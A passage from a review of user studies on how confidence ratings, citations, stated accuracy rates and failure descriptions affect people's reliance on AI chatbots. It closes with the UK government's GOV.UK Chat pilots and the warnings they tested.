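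Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw a high or low confidence rating, shown as a label, a speech bubble or a percentage (85% or 30%). The rest saw source icons, either alone or with a sentence that expressed high or low confidence. As in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the confidence level did not depend on whether the answer was right.

The formats differed very little. Ratings of the answer's accuracy, for example, ranged from about 3.66 to 3.79 out of 5 across the formats the researchers singled out, and no two formats differed significantly. Confidence labels and source icons produced slightly more initial trust than percentages.

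Whether the confidence rating was high or low also had a small effect. People who saw a rating scored high-confidence answers 3.77 for accuracy and low-confidence answers 3.62. Right answers also scored 3.77 and wrong answers 3.62. A rating unrelated to accuracy thus influenced people as much as whether the answer was right, which is a strong argument against showing a confidence rating that has not passed a test of whether it tracks accuracy.

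Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer was right, which affected trust far more than any signal had. Trust was 1.94 standard deviations higher for right answers than for wrong ones, compared with a difference of 0.08 before participants knew. On average, trust fell by 0.57 points among people who had seen a high-confidence rating and by 0.41 among those who had seen a low one.

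The researchers suggest that designers should err on the side of low confidence, because people react badly to confident mistakes. This could protect a chatbot's reputation, but marking most answers as doubtful would be close to showing a persistent disclaimer.

The experiment measured perceptions of a single screenshot. Participants made no decision based on the answer and could not open the sources, so the results do not show whether any format reduces over-reliance or encourages checking. The differences may have been small partly because participants had little reason to pay attention.

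Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight chatbot users, who disagreed about what a confidence score meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One participant assumed a very confident chatbot had already verified its answer and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that." For this user, even an accurate score could discourage checking. The researchers recommend explaining what the score means and how the system calculates it, but they did not test whether an explanation would help.

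## Giving sources with each answer

The parking chatbot could follow its answer about the fee with a link to the city's price list. This could reduce over-reliance by making the answer easier to check. A resident who would not have searched for the price list may open it when it is one click away, and see that the fee is $60, not the $40 the chatbot gave. But a resident may also take the link itself as a sign that the answer is right, and pay $40 without opening it.

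Both effects can occur at once. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 residents the wrong fee, and 80 would accept it without a link. With a link, 25 residents open the price list, and 10 of them accept the fee instead of 20. The other 75 don't open the link but find it reassuring, so 70 of them accept the fee instead of 60. The total is still 80. The overall effect of a citation therefore depends on how many people open it and what they find.

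A statement about the chatbot's data as a whole can also reassure people, but it gives them nothing to open.

### Links to accurate sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, began by watching 16 people answer factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. On their first attempt, participants agreed with 33 of ChatGPT's 34 right answers and 9 of its 13 wrong ones. They then tried the same questions again with follow-up prompts, such as a request for sources.

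Across both attempts, participants reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in 7 of these cases they had checked sources. One participant had to work out how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT had used the wrong board size, and the participant noticed this only after checking the sources.

The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 Americans. Each participant answered eight difficult questions with two possible answers. For each question, they saw a prepared response from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. An answer could come with a paragraph of explanation, three links, both or neither. The links were real and relevant, and the linked pages were mostly accurate. The researchers let participants open the links but asked them not to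 search the internet themselves.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

The first row looks odd because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers seemed more plausible than its right ones.

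Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Links alone reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points and raised acceptance of right ones by about 6, as we would expect if links made answers easier to check. The effect of links differed significantly between right and wrong answers (p = 0.002), although the increase for right answers was not significant.

Whether links work better alone or with an explanation depends on how often the chatbot is right. At Theta's 50% accuracy, people answered 52.6% of the questions correctly with links alone and 51.5% with links and an explanation. If people treated a more accurate chatbot the same way, adding an explanation would help once the chatbot was right more than about 57% of the time. At 80% accuracy, people would score about 65% with links alone and 69% with both, compared with 80% if they accepted every answer.

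A self-contradictory explanation can also help people find an error. One of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it listed were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, or about half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of wrong answers with consistent ones. But only three explanations contained contradictions, so differences between the questions may account for some of this gap.

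### Who opened the links

Participants opened at least one link in 25.8% of the answers that included links. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and 45 opened links in all four answers that had them. Participants were no more likely to open a link when the answer was wrong (25.0%) than when it was right (26.6%).

When Theta was wrong, people accepted its answer 63.0% of the time if they opened a link, 75.8% if they left the links closed, and 80.5% if they received no links. People who opened links also made better decisions when Theta was right, but they spent about twice as long on the question (2.1 minutes against 1.1). Since participants chose whether to open the links, part of the difference may be that careful people both check more and make fewer mistakes.

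The 63.0% is still high for people who had opened mostly accurate sources. In Blanchard and colleagues' terms, many of them seem to have attempted verification without succeeding.

Participants in this experiment also treated links as a sign of quality. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links raised people's confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7 and reduced the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 47%. Twenty-nine participants wrote that they had rejected answers for lack of sources, and one called missing links "a red flag." Theta's unsourced answers were no worse than its sourced ones, so missing links were not a good reason to reject an answer.

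This reassurance did not increase over-reliance overall. Even people who did not open the links accepted slightly fewer wrong answers than people who had no links. This is surprising because we would expect people who did not check to be less careful, and the experiment does not show why it happened.

### Links that do not support the answer

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested links with a much larger sample but measured trust instead of reliance. They recruited 4,927 Americans to match the adult population by age, gender and ethnicity, although people over 65 were underrepresented. Participants rated nine answers from Google's AI Overviews on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. The trust score combined ratings of how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was.

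Adding links raised trust by 0.09 points on a 7-point scale, and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.12 points. When the researchers replaced one link with one that was broken or led to an irrelevant page, trust fell by only 0.02 points, which was not significant. Li and Aral conclude that references increase trust even when they are incorrect or invented.

The test was milder than this conclusion suggests, because the answer's other links were still valid. A more striking example is Google's answer about government policies to fight inflation, which mistakenly included policies to fight the opposite problem, deflation, and cited an article about deflation. Links still raised trust in this answer significantly.

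Li and Aral counted all the clicks on each page, including those needed to rate the answer, but did not record how often people opened the links. People who had links made about a third of a click more per page than people without them, and spent about six seconds longer on each page. This suggests that they opened links only occasionally. The extra time was concentrated in the first three answers, so people may have become less interested in the links with practice.

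Another group saw highlighting instead of links. Green meant Google had found content similar to the statement, while orange meant it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Highlighting lowered trust by an average of 0.16 points. The abstract describes this effect as occurring "whether that confidence is high or low," but participants saw either orange alone or both colors, never green alone. Trust was 0.34 points lower with orange alone. If people saw the two versions about equally often, nearly all of the average drop came from the orange-only version.

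Losing trust in the orange statements may have been reasonable, because the researchers had used orange to mark claims with conflicting evidence. The confidence ratings in *When Should I Trust This?*, by contrast, were unrelated to accuracy.

### Random citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) went further and showed some participants citations that had nothing to do with the answer. They asked 303 people to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot based on GPT-4 and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw no citations, one or five. The relevant citations came from a web search for the answer, and the unrelated ones were picked at random from searches for other participants' questions.

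Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant, so one citation raised trust about as much as five did.

Ding and colleagues report that citations raised trust even when they were random. Relevant citations raised trust by an estimated 0.39 points. Random ones raised it by 0.27 points less, which is only about 0.13 points more than no citations, and the researchers did not test whether this small difference could be due to chance. They also analyzed about 3,000 ratings as if they were independent, although each person gave about ten, so the results are less certain than the p-values indicate.

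The 0.27-point difference in trust between relevant and random citations is puzzling. Each citation appeared as a number, and participants saw its web address only if they moved the mouse over it. Until then, random and relevant citations looked the same. Participants checked citations this way for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%). To explain the whole difference, checking random citations would have had to lower trust in an answer by nearly 3 points. But the answers with random citations that participants checked still had an average trust rating of 7.55, close to the average for answers without citations.

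Chance differences between the groups, which had 110 and 87 people, therefore probably explain much of the gap. The study's design provides a simpler argument for treating citations as marks of quality. On nine answers in ten, people could not tell a relevant citation from a random one, so any trust they placed in it could not have depended on what the source contained.

### Whether checking lowers trust

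People trusted an answer less when they had checked its citations. Ding and colleagues had predicted this from the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone involves not monitoring them. On this view, people check citations because they already doubt the answer, though what they find could also make them doubt it.

The experiment cannot fully separate these explanations, because people chose when to check. The researchers found no significant difference between ratings of the three answers before a check and the three after it, even when the citation was random. Checking therefore did not noticeably reduce trust in the chatbot as a whole, though it may have reduced trust in the answer people had just checked.

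Hovering over a citation number is also a weak form of checking, because it shows a web address but not the page's contents, and people can do it by accident. Of those who saw five citations, 58% hovered over a number at least once, compared with 25% of those who saw one citation.

The Theta experiment offers better evidence that checking can lower trust. People who opened links gave lower ratings for how well Theta had justified its answer, by 0.79 points when the answer was wrong and 0.25 points when it was right. Prior doubt does not easily explain the larger drop for wrong answers, because people opened links about equally often for right and wrong ones. It seems likely that some people checked because they had doubts, and that reading the source increased those doubts when the answer was wrong. If so, at least part of the drop in trust was desirable. An experiment could test this explanation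 by randomly requiring some people to open the links.

### Why links raised trust but reduced reliance

These experiments seem to disagree about whether links are helpful, partly because they measured different things. If Kim and colleagues had collected only ratings, their results would have resembled those of the other two experiments. When Theta gave wrong answers without explanations, adding links raised ratings of how well it justified them from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7, but people accepted fewer of these answers.

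The sources also differed in quality. Theta's links gave people a good chance of spotting a wrong answer, while a random or broken link could at most show that an answer lacked support. Higher trust is also not necessarily a mistake. Most answers in Li and Aral's study had valid links, so people who trusted them slightly more were not clearly worse off.

Finally, participants had different reasons to look at the sources. Theta's users had to choose an answer and could look for it in the linked pages. Participants in the other two experiments only had to give a rating, which they could do without looking at any source.

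None of the three experiments tested whether people accept a wrong answer when it comes with an irrelevant or invented source, which is the most worrying case. Kim and colleagues warn that poor sources could worsen over-reliance by making answers look more trustworthy. The trust ratings make this plausible but do not show how often it would happen.

### Telling people when an answer lacks sources

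A mark of quality can help people who never check, if better answers are more likely to have it. Łajewska and Balog (2026) tested this in *Trust Me on This* with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds documents and uses them to write an answer. They showed crowd workers pairs of answers to the same question. The better answer drew on relevant passages, while the weaker one covered only part of the subject or came from the language model's memory alone.

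Workers chose which of two answers they trusted more, then chose again after seeing the same answers with additional, truthful information. Depending on the question, the better answer came with a list of supporting passages, links from each statement to a passage, or a note that it covered several aspects of the subject. The weaker answer came with a statement of its shortcomings, such as having "no traceable origin."

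Workers preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without this information and 165 with it. In 69 cases, they switched from the weaker answer to the better one, including 27 with links from each statement and 23 with a list of passages. The three kinds of information went with different questions, so these numbers do not show which kind works best.

Only 21 workers took part in the experiment, and six of them supplied 180 of the 300 judgments. No group judged the answers twice without extra information, so some workers may have changed their minds because they had a second look or guessed what the researchers wanted. The experiment also did not measure whether workers opened sources or acted on the answers.

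In 45% of the comparisons, workers did not prefer the better answer even with the extra information. Many favored an answer because it was clearer or more practical. Workers also tended to dismiss sources for subjective questions, such as which Marvel film is best.

These results support telling users when an answer has no source, which is more informative than attaching similar-looking links to every answer. The parking chatbot, for example, could say that it found no page about a particular rule. Like the notices about missing survey data in Kaate and colleagues' study, this message gives users a reason to doubt one answer without doubting the rest.

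### Reliance when web search is available

People who use a chatbot can usually also search the web. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and let them use any source they liked. Each page showed an answer from a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with working links, and a button that opened a Google search for the question. Three of the chatbot's six answers were wrong. A browser extension recorded which pages people visited.

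People still relied on the chatbot even though they could easily check its answers. After adjustment for other factors, the odds that a participant answered correctly were about eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. Because every participant had access to web search, the experiment cannot show how much this access reduced reliance.

Whether people checked an answer depended much more on the person than on the question. Eighty-two participants opened web pages other than AI tools for all six questions, while 63 did so for none. Checking rates did not differ significantly between the chatbot's right and wrong answers. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open such pages, but they rated their trust after the task, which may have influenced their ratings.

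People who opened more of these pages were not significantly more accurate. This may be because Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which online sources conflict, and used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. A quick search could therefore seem to confirm the mistake. People who consulted more AI sources were more accurate overall, but not significantly so when the chatbot was wrong.

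The chatbot's links accounted for only 1% of the non-AI pages people opened, so those who wanted to check an answer nearly always looked elsewhere. They may have found the search button more convenient or preferred sources that the chatbot had not selected. In either case, the citations did very little to reduce the effort of checking.

Half of the participants received the same information in a friendlier style, with emojis and openings such as "Amazing question!" They were more likely than the others to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong (p = 0.03).

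### How often people check

Rates of checking vary widely, partly because researchers count different things.

| Experiment | What counted as checking | How often people checked |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, think-aloud study | Looking at sources that ChatGPT provided | 64% of the cases with sources |
| Kim and colleagues, Theta experiment | Opening at least one link | 26% of answers with links; 39% of people at least once |
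| Ding and colleagues | Moving the mouse over a citation | 10% of answers with citations; 42% of people at least once |
| Yazan and colleagues | Opening a web page other than an AI tool | 68% of people at least once; 41% on every question |

The think-aloud rate is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use, because a researcher was watching and had suggested asking for sources. The high rate in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues includes searches that people started themselves, so it is weak evidence of how often they would open a chatbot's citations.

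Designers might be able to increase these rates. Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting sources or placing them above the explanation, since people seemed slightly less likely to open links when they also had an explanation to read (p = 0.09). In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) compared a scientific and a friendly style in a health chatbot with 57 participants. They consider style a promising way to influence how often people visit source pages, but the small sample makes the evidence preliminary.

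Getting more people to click on sources will not help much if they then have to search a long page for the relevant fact. The parking chatbot could link directly to the fee for the resident's zone and show that line of the price list beside its answer. This would make checking easier even for people who never open a link, but only if the chatbot chose the right zone.

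## Telling users where and how often the system fails

A link to the price list lets a resident check her parking fee, but she still has to decide whether to check it. A city that has tested its chatbot can tell her more than "I can make mistakes." It could describe a mistake the chatbot often makes ("I often give last year's fee for zone C"), show her an example, or state that the chatbot answers 80% of questions correctly.

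Most experiments on these disclosures used classifiers, systems that sort images or records into categories such as "benign" and "melanoma." Only the experiment with consultants, described below, used a chatbot. Classifiers are easier to study because every answer is one of a few labels and researchers can decide which answers will be wrong.

### Describing failures on particular kinds of input

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, gave people descriptions of how well an AI system performed on particular kinds of input. They recruited 225 people online and gave each person one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images, or identifying birds. For each task, one group worked alone, a second saw the system's answers, and a third saw both the answers and the descriptions. Each group had only about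 25 people, so the experiment could easily miss modest effects.

The researchers wrote the system's answers to control its errors. Each person labeled 30 items. The system was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only two of five items of one difficult kind and one of five of another. When a difficult item came up, the third group also read, for example, that "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance" or that the system confused two particular categories 80% of the time.

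| Task | Difficult kinds of item | Overall accuracy with descriptions | Accuracy on difficult items, compared with seeing only the system's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Under 50 words; more than three exclamation marks | About 14 points higher than working alone | No significant difference |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference | No significant difference |
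| Birds | Two species of wren; two species of woodpecker | About 8 points higher than working alone | Higher for woodpeckers only |

People with descriptions did not have significantly higher overall accuracy on any of the tasks than people who saw only the system's answers. Much of the improvement over working alone could therefore have come from the system rather than the descriptions. People with descriptions corrected significantly more errors on only one of the six difficult kinds of item, so Blanchard and colleagues overstate the result when they write that the descriptions improved error verification and appropriate reliance in all three domains.

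People who saw only the system's answers identified the woodpeckers less accurately than people working alone, because they accepted its mistakes. People who also read the descriptions avoided this loss of accuracy. They could tell the two species apart once they had a reason to look, and the description included the likely alternative.

People working alone on the satellite images were already right about 90% of the time, and those who saw the system's answers noticed its mistakes without help, so there was little room for improvement.

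With the hotel reviews, people had the opposite problem. They scored only about 56% on their own, so knowing that the system was probably wrong did not make the right answer obvious. But there were only two possible answers, so if the system is right on 20% of a certain kind of review, the opposite answer is right on 80%. Someone who reversed the system's answer whenever a description appeared, and accepted it otherwise, would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87%. People who saw the descriptions averaged about 70%, slightly below the system's own 73%. An explicit instruction such as "the opposite is usually right" might have helped, but Cabrera and colleagues did not test one.

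They also argue that descriptions made people rely more on the system's other answers, because its faults seemed confined to a few known areas. This would be valuable, but the evidence is only suggestive. On ordinary reviews, people given descriptions did about 20 points better than people working alone, and people who saw only the system's answers did about 14 points better. The difference between those two gains was not significant.

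People seemed to get better at using the descriptions with practice. In the review task, they started at about the same accuracy as people without descriptions, then improved by about 0.6 points with each review. Their ratings of the system's helpfulness and their trust in it did not differ significantly from those of people without descriptions.

Two features of the experiment probably helped the descriptions work. First, Cabrera and colleagues told everyone who used the system that it was 90% accurate, although it was right on only 73% of the items, so the descriptions may have worked partly by correcting this false impression. Second, each description appeared beside the item it applied to, much like a caution attached to a doubtful answer. Participants did not have to remember a list of weaknesses or recognize when one applied. By contrast, a resident who reads about zone C in the parking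 chatbot's opening message has to remember it when she asks about her fee and know that she lives in zone C.

### Demonstrating a weakness

Another approach is to show people how the system goes wrong. For *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 UK adults in October 2025 to judge 15 predictions each from a classifier that looks for melanoma in photographs of skin lesions. With each photograph, participants saw the melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was likely to be, and a map of the areas that had influenced it. They then rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy, each from 0 to 100.

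Before the task, each person saw one of five introductions, assigned at random:

- No example predictions.
- Two confident predictions.
- Two unconfident predictions.
- One confident and one unconfident prediction.
- One of each, plus a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph can change the prediction a great deal, even though the lesion is the same.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that only the last introduction reliably affected how well people's ratings of the predictions matched the system's performance. Although it demonstrated a weakness, people who saw it reported an average trust of 73.1, compared with 66.8 among people who had seen no examples. Their estimates of accuracy were also about 6 points higher.

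The demonstration itself may not have caused this difference, because people in the last group had also seen two examples. A better comparison group is the people who saw one confident and one unconfident prediction but no demonstration. Compared with them, the last group gave ratings only about 2 points higher for trust and 3 points higher for accuracy, and neither difference was significant.

Higher ratings would be an improvement only if people had been underrating the system. The researchers measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and six measures of the system's performance, such as the share of correct predictions. These distances differed significantly between the groups given the last introduction and the one without examples on three of the six measures for trust and four for estimated accuracy. The introduction therefore affected calibration, but the main article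 does not report which group's ratings were closer to the system's actual performance, so the result does not show that calibration improved.

The analysis also used each person's average rating across the 15 predictions, so someone who rated every prediction 70 would appear perfectly calibrated if 70% of them were right, even without identifying any of the wrong ones. Participants made no medical decisions, so the experiment did not measure over-reliance.

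The predictions people saw seemed to affect calibration much more than the introductions did. Which of the five sets of 15 cases a person saw explained 31% of the variation in calibration for trust and 33% for estimated accuracy, while the introductions explained about 3%. Ventura and colleagues infer that experience with a system matters more than information given in advance.

However, part of this contrast comes from how calibration is calculated, because the system performed better on some sets than on others. If everyone had rated every prediction 70, they would have been well calibrated on a set with 70% correct predictions and poorly calibrated on a set with 50%. The set would then have explained all the variation in calibration, even though nobody had learned anything from it. The sets explained 6% to 7% of the variation in the ratings themselves, and the introductions explained another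 5%, so the two were much closer in importance.

The researchers found no evidence that calibration improved as people worked through the 15 cases. One likely reason is that participants did not learn which predictions were right, unlike the puzzle solvers who improved in Shaw and Nave's third study.

### Stating an overall accuracy rate

An accuracy rate is shorter than a list of failures, but it doesn't show users which answers are wrong. Suppose the parking chatbot tells residents that it answers 75% of yes-or-no questions correctly. A resident can use that rate to decide whether to rely on the chatbot or on her own judgment, but if she knows nothing else, she has equal reason to accept every answer. If she would be right less often on her own, she should accept all of them, which would give her 75 right answers out of 100. If she instead tried to match the stated rate by accepting 75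 answers at random and reversing the other 25, she would get only about 63 right.

People do not seem to use an accuracy rate even in this limited way. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023), 281 people approved or rejected ten loan applications, first alone and then with a classifier's recommendation. One group saw only the recommendations. A second group also read that the classifier was 75% accurate. A third group read both this and a comparison, such as that the classifier was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast. The classifier was right on seven of the ten applications.

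Stating the rate did not significantly change how often people followed the system or how well they told its right recommendations from its wrong ones. Final scores averaged 54% without the rate, 55% with it, and 48% among people who also read a comparison. Anyone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 70%.

About half of people's mistakes came from following wrong recommendations, and the other half came from ignoring correct ones. A message that only made people trust the system more would have prevented some of these mistakes and caused others.

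He and colleagues suggest that people overestimated their own ability. In a pilot study, 20 people who received no recommendations scored only 43% on average. To use a system's accuracy rate, people need a realistic idea of their own accuracy, which the rate doesn't give them. Difficulty understanding the percentage seems a less likely explanation, since explaining it with familiar comparisons did not help. In a second study with 248 people, such comparisons also did not produce appropriate reliance.

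Stating a higher accuracy rate may have more effect. In an earlier experiment by Yin and colleagues, described by He and colleagues, people predicted whether someone would want to see a date again. Without a stated rate, participants' final decisions agreed with the system's about 75% of the time. Stating an accuracy of 60% or 70% did not change this, and stating 90% or 95% raised agreement to only 80%. The effect disappeared once people saw, midway through the task, how accurate the system had been.

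*The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022) also found that observed performance outweighed false statements. Its classifiers were right 60% or 90% of the time, and people agreed more often with the better classifier even when the researchers had told them it was only 60% accurate. True information did seem to help somewhat, since people judged the faces more accurately when they knew the rate than when they had to work it out from experience. But even people who knew their classifier was 90% accurate were right only 65% of the time, because they often overruled it.

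These results may not transfer well to chatbots. Participants could form their own impression of how good the classifiers were, but people who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject often can't tell whether its answers are right. A stated accuracy rate might matter more to them because they have less evidence of their own. It would also be harder to interpret, because a chatbot's accuracy depends on what people ask. A rate based on simple questions about permits would mislead a resident with a complicated appeal.

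### Training consultants to use GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026; first released as a working paper in 2023) is the best-known experiment on people using a chatbot beyond its abilities. The title refers to how AI handles some tasks well but fails at others that seem equally difficult to people. The participants were 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), and the chatbot ran on GPT-4, now an old model.

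About half of the consultants received a task that the researchers had designed to be too hard for GPT-4 without careful human guidance. They used a spreadsheet and interview notes to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The interviews contained details that changed the answer, although the spreadsheet seemed to be enough on its own. One group worked without AI, a second used GPT-4, and a third used GPT-4 after receiving an overview of how to use it.

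| Group | Correct recommendation | Average time | Coherence of the recommendation (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and overview | 60.0% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

The overview clearly did not remove the harm, since consultants who received it were still about 25 percentage points less likely to be right than those without AI. The evidence that it increased the harm is weaker, because the difference between the two GPT-4 groups was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08).

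Whether this counts against disclosing limits depends on what the overview contained, and descriptions of it differ. The journal article calls it a "prompt engineering overview," with videos and documents that explained effective ways to use the tool, and does not mention limits in this description. BCG's own account says the overview covered how to prompt GPT-4 and the technology's limitations. Axios' *How AI can put mistakes into overdrive* (2023) quotes BCG analysts who wrote that even participants "warned about the possibility of wrong answers" did not challenge GPT-4 when it made things up.

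A warning that answers may be wrong is general. A specific disclosure for this task would have told consultants that GPT-4 tends to miss details in interview notes that change the meaning of a spreadsheet. Nothing in the journal article indicates that the overview told them this, so the result is poor evidence against specific disclosures.

The lessons on prompting may also have made consultants more comfortable with GPT-4, counteracting any information about its limits. Consultants with the overview finished significantly faster than the other GPT-4 users. In the other half of the experiment, where the tasks suited GPT-4, they also produced slightly better work (5.9 against 5.7 out of 10). The same may have happened in the experiment by Rismani and colleagues, where people accepted more faulty suggestions after a fuller explanation of a writing assistant. Separating the effect of the lessons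 from that of the information about limits would require a group that learned only about GPT-4's limits.

Consultants might have missed the problem because the advice read well. Even among wrong recommendations, graders found those written with GPT-4 more coherent than those written without it, so a consultant who judged the advice by how well it read would have had little reason to return to the interview notes. Candelon, Krayer and colleagues (2023), in *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI*, similarly warn that the tool's persuasiveness makes it hard to notice when it does not suit a task.

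### Why specific disclosure is harder for a general chatbot

One sentence is enough to tell users that a classifier confuses two woodpecker species. *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (2022) summarizes research showing that people can more easily judge a system's accuracy when its errors are consistent and a simple boundary separates them from its correct answers. A general chatbot's failures are more scattered. Dell'Acqua and colleagues quote Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who noted that models making dramatic progress could still miscount the letter R in "strawberry." Telling users about this weakness doesn't help them decide whether to trust the same model's advice on a lease.

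A longer list would cover more failures, but fewer people would read or remember it. Cabrera and colleagues recommend short descriptions of only the most common or most serious failures. Any failure left off the list may seem less likely than it is.

A chatbot could shorten the list by naming broader categories for users to check, such as its numbers, quotations and legal claims. But Blanchard and colleagues point out that none of the studies they reviewed compared a risky category of content with a safer one, so it is unclear whether users would check the named categories more closely.

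Someone also has to match each question to the list. In the bird task, the researchers knew which items were difficult and displayed the description with those items. A chatbot would have to recognize difficult questions to do the same. If it can do this reliably, its operator may prefer to withhold the answer. For example, the parking chatbot could respond to every question about zone C fees by sending the resident to the price list.

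Finally, a list of failures describes only one version of a system. Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that the next model may be able to do a task that the current one can't. If BCG had warned its consultants in 2023 not to use GPT-4 for problems like the brand analysis, the same warning could later have led them to reject good advice from a better model. New versions can also introduce new failures. Cabrera and colleagues cite interviews in which developers reported that fixing one problem sometimes caused unrelated ones, which an old list would not include.

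Cabrera and colleagues therefore suggest updating the descriptions whenever the model changes. This could also correct beliefs that users formed about the old version. They propose gathering failure reports from users as well as developers, which might help an operator find problems that its own tests missed.

Updating this information is more practical for a narrow service than for a general chatbot. The city could put the same set of parking questions to each new version and compare the answers with its published rules. It would need a fairly large set to estimate accuracy on any one subject precisely. If the chatbot answered 12 of 20 fee questions correctly, its true accuracy on such questions could plausibly be between about 39% and 78%. That result would justify advising residents to check their fees, but not claiming that the chatbot gets fees right 60% of the time.

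## Disclosure in chatbots the public already uses

GOV.UK Chat, the UK government's chatbot, uses most of the kinds of disclosure described so far: a scope statement, a data-source statement, a general warning, a reminder to check each answer, and links. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which built the chatbot, has published accounts of its design and testing since January 2024. These accounts describe how users understood the messages but include no controlled comparison of different messages.

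### Trust in the GOV.UK name

In 2023, GDS invited 1,000 people to try an early version that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that some users underestimated or dismissed the risk of errors because they associated GOV.UK with credibility and a duty of care. The database students who relied on their instructor's approval reasoned similarly. GDS did not report how many users thought this way or whether any of them acted on a wrong answer.

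*How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) describes three misunderstandings among users. Some believed answers would be wrong only if they had asked badly. Some believed answers could not be wrong, because the information came from GOV.UK. Others expected to spot any mistakes themselves.

A general warning that a chatbot can make mistakes directly contradicts only the belief that its answers cannot be wrong. Users who expect to spot mistakes can accept this warning and still see no need to open a link.

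The designers also made GOV.UK Chat look different from the rest of the website, with an avatar, an emoji in the welcome message and the label "experimental." GOV.UK's crown logo could weaken these signals, because users took it to mean that the tool was trustworthy.

### Getting users to read the warning

GDS first put a short notice about errors on the start page and later tried a separate "before you start" page. The designers found neither effective enough. They then moved the warning into the chat, as a series of messages timed so that new users could read each one before the next appeared. Users also had to choose between "I understand" and "tell me more."

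These messages explained that generative AI can invent information and present it confidently. GDS described this as a limitation of all such systems so that users would not think it was unique to GOV.UK Chat. The messages did not say which questions the chatbot was likely to get wrong.

After these changes, just under 80% of research participants understood the warning's main point, that the chatbot's answers could be inaccurate. The designers wrote that this was much higher than before, but they had previously asked the question slightly differently, and they published neither the earlier figure nor the number of participants. They had also changed the timing, the buttons and the explanation, so it is unclear which change helped.

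The GOV.UK app uses a shorter version with three opening messages, which lead product manager Sam Dub listed in reply to a reader's comment on *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). One states the chatbot's purpose and scope, one encourages users to double-check answers, and one explains how GDS uses data from conversations. GDS has not published evidence on whether users understand this version as well as the longer one.

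According to *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the government's public record of how the tool works, each answer comes with links to its source pages and a reminder to check it. The only human review the record lists is the user's own checking.

The official help page, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), warns that AI tools can "hallucinate" and says this one "only uses GOV.UK guidance to answer questions." The second statement could strengthen the belief that answers cannot be wrong because they come from GOV.UK.

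### What the pilots measured

In the first of two larger pilots, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a website. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in a test version of the app. GDS assessed the answers using experts and automated tools, and counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards for published GOV.UK content. By this measure, accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. Many of the inaccurate answers dealt with only part of the user's question.

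Higher accuracy also makes checking less rewarding. Someone who checks every answer can find a fault in about one in four at 76% accuracy, but in only one in ten at 90%. Users might reasonably have checked less often as the chatbot improved, but the published results do not show whether they did.

| Question about users | What GDS has published |
|---|---|
| Did they notice the warning? | The first two versions were not effective enough; no figures |
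| Did they understand it? | Just under 80% knew that answers could be inaccurate |
| Did they check answers? | Some followed links to learn more or for reassurance; no rate |
| Did they accept wrong answers? | Nothing |

Users told GDS that they appreciated the features for double-checking answers, but they may have valued the links without opening them. They also saw the links as a sign of credibility, as participants did in the experiments on citations.

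Satisfaction is a poor substitute for the missing measures. In the 2023 pilot, just under 65% of the 157 people surveyed were satisfied. In the app pilot, which used a much newer model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, 64% were satisfied. The app survey had only 45 responses, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that people were more satisfied with a more accurate chatbot.

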